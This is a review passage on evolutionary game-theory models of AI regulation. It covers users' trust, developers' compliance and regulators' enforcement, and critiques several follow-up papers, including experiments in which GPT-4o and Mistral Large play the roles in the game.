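A more serious problem is that the third version offers no option to trust unconditionally, just as the healthcare model did not let patients accept treatment without punishing. While all regulators enforce, users who trusted unconditionally would do as well as those who trusted conditionally, and slightly better if checking took any time or money. Unconditional trust would then spread until fewer than one user in eight checked, and regulators would then gain by giving up enforcement. The paper is right that discerning users keep regulators enforcing, but it doesn't explain why users would keep checking. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) build a later model around the cost of checking and object that earlier models treated trust as the same thing as adoption.

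The result also requires regulators' income to rise and fall with the use of AI. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that taxes on AI sales could fund regulation, or that governments could invest more in it as uptake grows. But many public agencies have a budget that doesn't depend on how many people use the product they oversee. A lax regulator with a fixed budget would lose no income when users left, so the incentive that makes the third version work would disappear.

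Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge several omissions. Users cannot choose between AI systems, companies cannot move to a laxer jurisdiction, and the model does not fully capture the race between developers. A developer's payoff doesn't depend on other developers at all, so being second to market doesn't reduce it. If complying also made a developer lose more than 1 in sales to faster rivals, the fine of 1.5 would no longer deter violation, even with every regulator enforcing and every user checking.

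## Later tests and extensions of the AI regulation model

Four later papers examine the claim that discerning users keep regulators working. Alalawi is not an author of any of them. The eighteen participants Teesside University lists for its workshop of 10–12 March 2025 wrote three of the papers, and they include nine of the 2024 paper's eleven authors. The fourth has 24 authors, all among the 29 participants the university lists for the workshop of 23–25 March 2026. Alalawi is on neither list. The follow-ups therefore come largely from the group that built the model, and none is an independent check.

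### Language models as the players

In April 2025, Buscemi and colleagues replaced the populations of players who copy one another with language models. Three copies of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the user, the developer and the regulator. The FAIRGAME program gave each player a written description of the game, including the full payoff table. The payoffs were those of the 2024 paper, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 or 5 and rewards of various sizes for regulators who caught violators. The players could not communicate, and they played either a single round or ten rounds in which they could react to earlier choices.

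| One-round games | Without conditional trust | With conditional trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Users mostly refuse AI, developers are mixed, and regulators enforce more as the reward rises | More trust, compliance and enforcement, even when enforcement is expensive |
| Mistral Large | Close to GPT-4o when enforcement is cheap, but mostly full cooperation when it is expensive | Mostly no trust, no compliance and no enforcement, even when enforcement is cheap |

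Only GPT-4o's one-round games with cheap enforcement and conditional trust match the 2024 result. The abstract nevertheless claims in general that incentives work under "full trust", while conditional trust may damage cooperation. "Full trust" refers to the version of the game without reputations. Users can still refuse AI in it, and GPT-4o's users mostly did, so the contrast fits Mistral Large much better than GPT-4o.

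Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large's players cooperated less at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that in repeated play with conditional trust, both models' users would refuse AI, although their results section seems to describe Mistral Large as largely cooperative in that setting too.

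They also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, in one-round games with conditional trust, low-cost enforcement and harmful unsafe AI. They cite the 2019 healthcare paper as the reason for choosing this setting, but presumably mean the AI regulation paper. General refusal to cooperate then became the main outcome in most cases, even for GPT-4o. Because one added line of description can reverse the results, they are a weak basis for predictions.

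#### Why the results differ

Mistral Large's refusal under conditional trust is possible under the same payoffs, although it seems to contradict the 2024 paper. When enforcement costs 0.5, full cooperation and no cooperation are both stable outcomes of a single game, because in either case no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The outcome depends on what each player expects of the others. Without a reward, a regulator again gains by enforcing only if the chance of trust exceeds one in seven. A developer gains by complying only if the chance of meeting both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator exceeds one in three.

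In the 2024 model, evolving populations move out of general refusal because conditional trust can spread by chance. This can't happen when a language model plays only one round. Its choice depends on what it predicts the other players will do, and a pessimistic prediction leads to refusal.

Mistral Large's good behaviour without conditional trust is harder to explain by the payoffs. At an enforcement cost of 5, a regulator facing a trusting user and a compliant developer earns −1 by enforcing and 4 by doing nothing. A player who enforces anyway is ignoring the payoffs, so these games don't show that unconditional trust gives regulators a reason to enforce.

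Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with attitudes from their training data, including public distrust of institutions. The instructions may also matter. The prompt that the same team published with its media model tells the player to output only its choice, which leaves no room to work through a long list of payoffs.

The experiment is poor evidence about people or institutions. It included no human players for comparison, and the two language models disagreed on the central question. Buscemi and colleagues liken the choice of model to the choice of a human sample, but three copies of one model are closer to a single participant playing every role. The results are more relevant to another question they raise, how AI agents would behave if organisations used them to help draft governance rules, though newer models have since overtaken the two tested.

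### Commentators who investigate

Alalawi and colleagues proposed adding academics and commentators to the model as a further population to inform users. Balabanova and colleagues did so in a March 2025 paper, which they published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026.

A commentator cooperates by paying to investigate, which always produces a correct recommendation, and defects by guessing. Users either follow the recommendations or never adopt AI. Commentators investigate developers in one version of the model and regulators in the other.

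If commentators always investigate regulators, the payoffs and main results are the same as those for conditional trust in the 2024 paper. If they always investigate developers, users trust, developers comply and regulators do nothing. Regulation becomes unnecessary because a developer whom commentators expose as unsafe loses the whole sale, so developers gain 3.5 by complying, compared with 1 under an enforcing regulator in the 2024 model.

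Commentators have interests of their own, however. When all users follow recommendations, investigating pays if

cost of investigating < p × (benefit of being right + penalty for being wrong),

where p is the chance that a guess is wrong. Balabanova and colleagues set p at one half and, in some examples, the benefit at 5 and the penalty at 1. An investigation is then worthwhile up to a cost of 3. They tried costs of 0.5 and 5, and at 5 the benefit of being right would have to exceed 9.

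When the cost of investigating is too high, recommendations become random. Safe and unsafe developers are then equally likely to lose the sale, so complying only reduces a developer's payoff by 0.5. At the values used in the main examples, regulators also gain nothing by enforcing the rules. Users keep following the recommendations if unsafe AI is still mildly useful to them, and stop using AI if unsafe AI is harmful. Consistent with this, Balabanova and colleagues found that accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators had little reputation to gain or lose.

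The condition for investigating looks more favourable than it should because p never changes. Once nearly all developers comply, a commentator could call every product safe without investigating and seldom be wrong, since the chance of error would equal the share of developers who violate the rules. With the benefit at 5, the penalty at 1 and a cost of 0.5, investigating would then pay only while more than one developer in twelve was unsafe. High compliance would therefore remove the reason to keep investigating, the same problem that undermined rewards for regulators in the 2024 model.

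The team also ran this game with GPT-4o and Mistral Large. When commentators investigated developers, the developers mostly complied and the regulators didn't enforce, as the theory predicts. When commentators investigated regulators, most regulators still didn't enforce. Balabanova and colleagues report this as a departure from the theory, but it may not be one. Their sample prompt sets the enforcement cost at 5, whereas the numerical analysis uses 0.5. If the runs also used 5, not enforcing was the better choice.

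### Users who pay for accurate news

In that model, commentators bear the cost of information, and users still cannot adopt AI without advice. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, changed both features and removed the regulator. Their users either always adopt AI, never adopt it, follow a free outlet that guesses, or pay for an outlet that judges developers correctly with probability q.

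This makes it possible to see whether users would go on paying once developers behave well. They wouldn't. In one example, a safe product is worth 0.4 to the user, an unsafe one costs the user 0.8, reliable news costs 0.05 and q is 90%. The gain from paying for news instead of adopting blindly is

0.67 − 0.76y,

where y is the share of safe developers. Paying is worthwhile only while y is below about 88%. Making the news free would raise that figure only to about 95%, because a source that is wrong one time in ten also steers users away from some safe products.

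In the same example, where safety costs the developer 0.2 and a sale is worth 0.4, complying is more profitable for the developer only while more than 62.5% of users follow the reliable outlet. This produces a cycle in which developers comply when enough users are informed, more users then adopt AI without checking the news, developers cut corners, and users return to the news.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that the cycle doesn't always start. In one example, the populations cycled when half of developers were safe at the outset, but collapsed into unsafe development and no adoption when only 45% were. Using another set of values, the researchers tried 1,172,286 starting points in the equations for very large populations, and 38.6% ended in collapse. Simulations of finite populations escaped that state because random changes of strategy kept reintroducing informed users.

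The paper's model has no regulators, so it cannot test whether users keep regulators working. It does support the objection that the 2024 model left out users who trust unconditionally. When such users are included, discernment among users rises and falls over time, and so does safety.

### Trust as checking less often

In *Trust or Check?*, from March 2026, Bashir and colleagues define trust as monitoring a developer less often. A user and a developer meet for ten rounds, and the developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Complying lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 a round. An unsafe developer receives a fixed penalty each round the user adopts. The table gives the user's average payoff per round in the main examples, where each check lowers the user's payoff by m.

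| User's strategy | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt first, then check every round and stop if the developer is unsafe | 4 − m | −0.08 − m |
| The same, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m |
| The same, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m |

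A user who checks can deter unsafe development more effectively than a small fine. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, while a safe developer earns 3.5. A user who checks buys from the unsafe developer only once in ten rounds, so the developer averages 0.39 a round. If all other users adopt blindly, about 11% of users need to check to make safe development more profitable.

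Even a small number of users who check developers may be hard to maintain. When a check costs 0.1, a user who checks less after three safe rounds does better than one who adopts blindly only if fewer than about 93% of developers are safe. At a cost of 0.5, that threshold drops to about 48%, and at 0.72 or above the strategy never does better than blind adoption.

Bashir and colleagues identify three outcomes that can be stable in very large populations. The first, in which users reject AI and developers stay unsafe, is stable if unsafe AI is harmful. The second, in which all users adopt unsafe AI, is stable if that AI is still useful to them and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. The third, in which all users adopt safe AI, is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

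The authors conclude that the good outcome requires both a sufficient penalty and a low enough checking cost. Of the two, only the penalty appears in their stability condition, and no user checks in the stable state. A low checking cost helps the populations reach that state and can also make up for a weak penalty. In runs with a penalty of 0.1, developers became fully compliant when the checking cost was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, compliance rose and fell in cycles, and at 1, users eventually abandoned AI.

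The authors also replaced copying with reinforcement learning, in which each player learns by trial and error from its own payoffs. Cooperation then survived higher checking costs. With 1% of choices made at random, it broke down when a check cost 2, half the benefit of a safe system. With 10% random choices, 56% of developers still complied at that cost. When players made 1% of choices at random but learned four times as fast, cooperation had vanished by the time a check cost 1.5. Slow learning and frequent random choices both keep some users checking after checking stops being the most profitable choice.

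These results do not show that discerning users keep regulators working, because the model has no regulators who could stop. It applies the penalty every time, at no cost to anyone who imposes it. Users can safely stop checking if the penalty is large enough, but this assumes that regulators would keep imposing it, which the 2024 paper examined.
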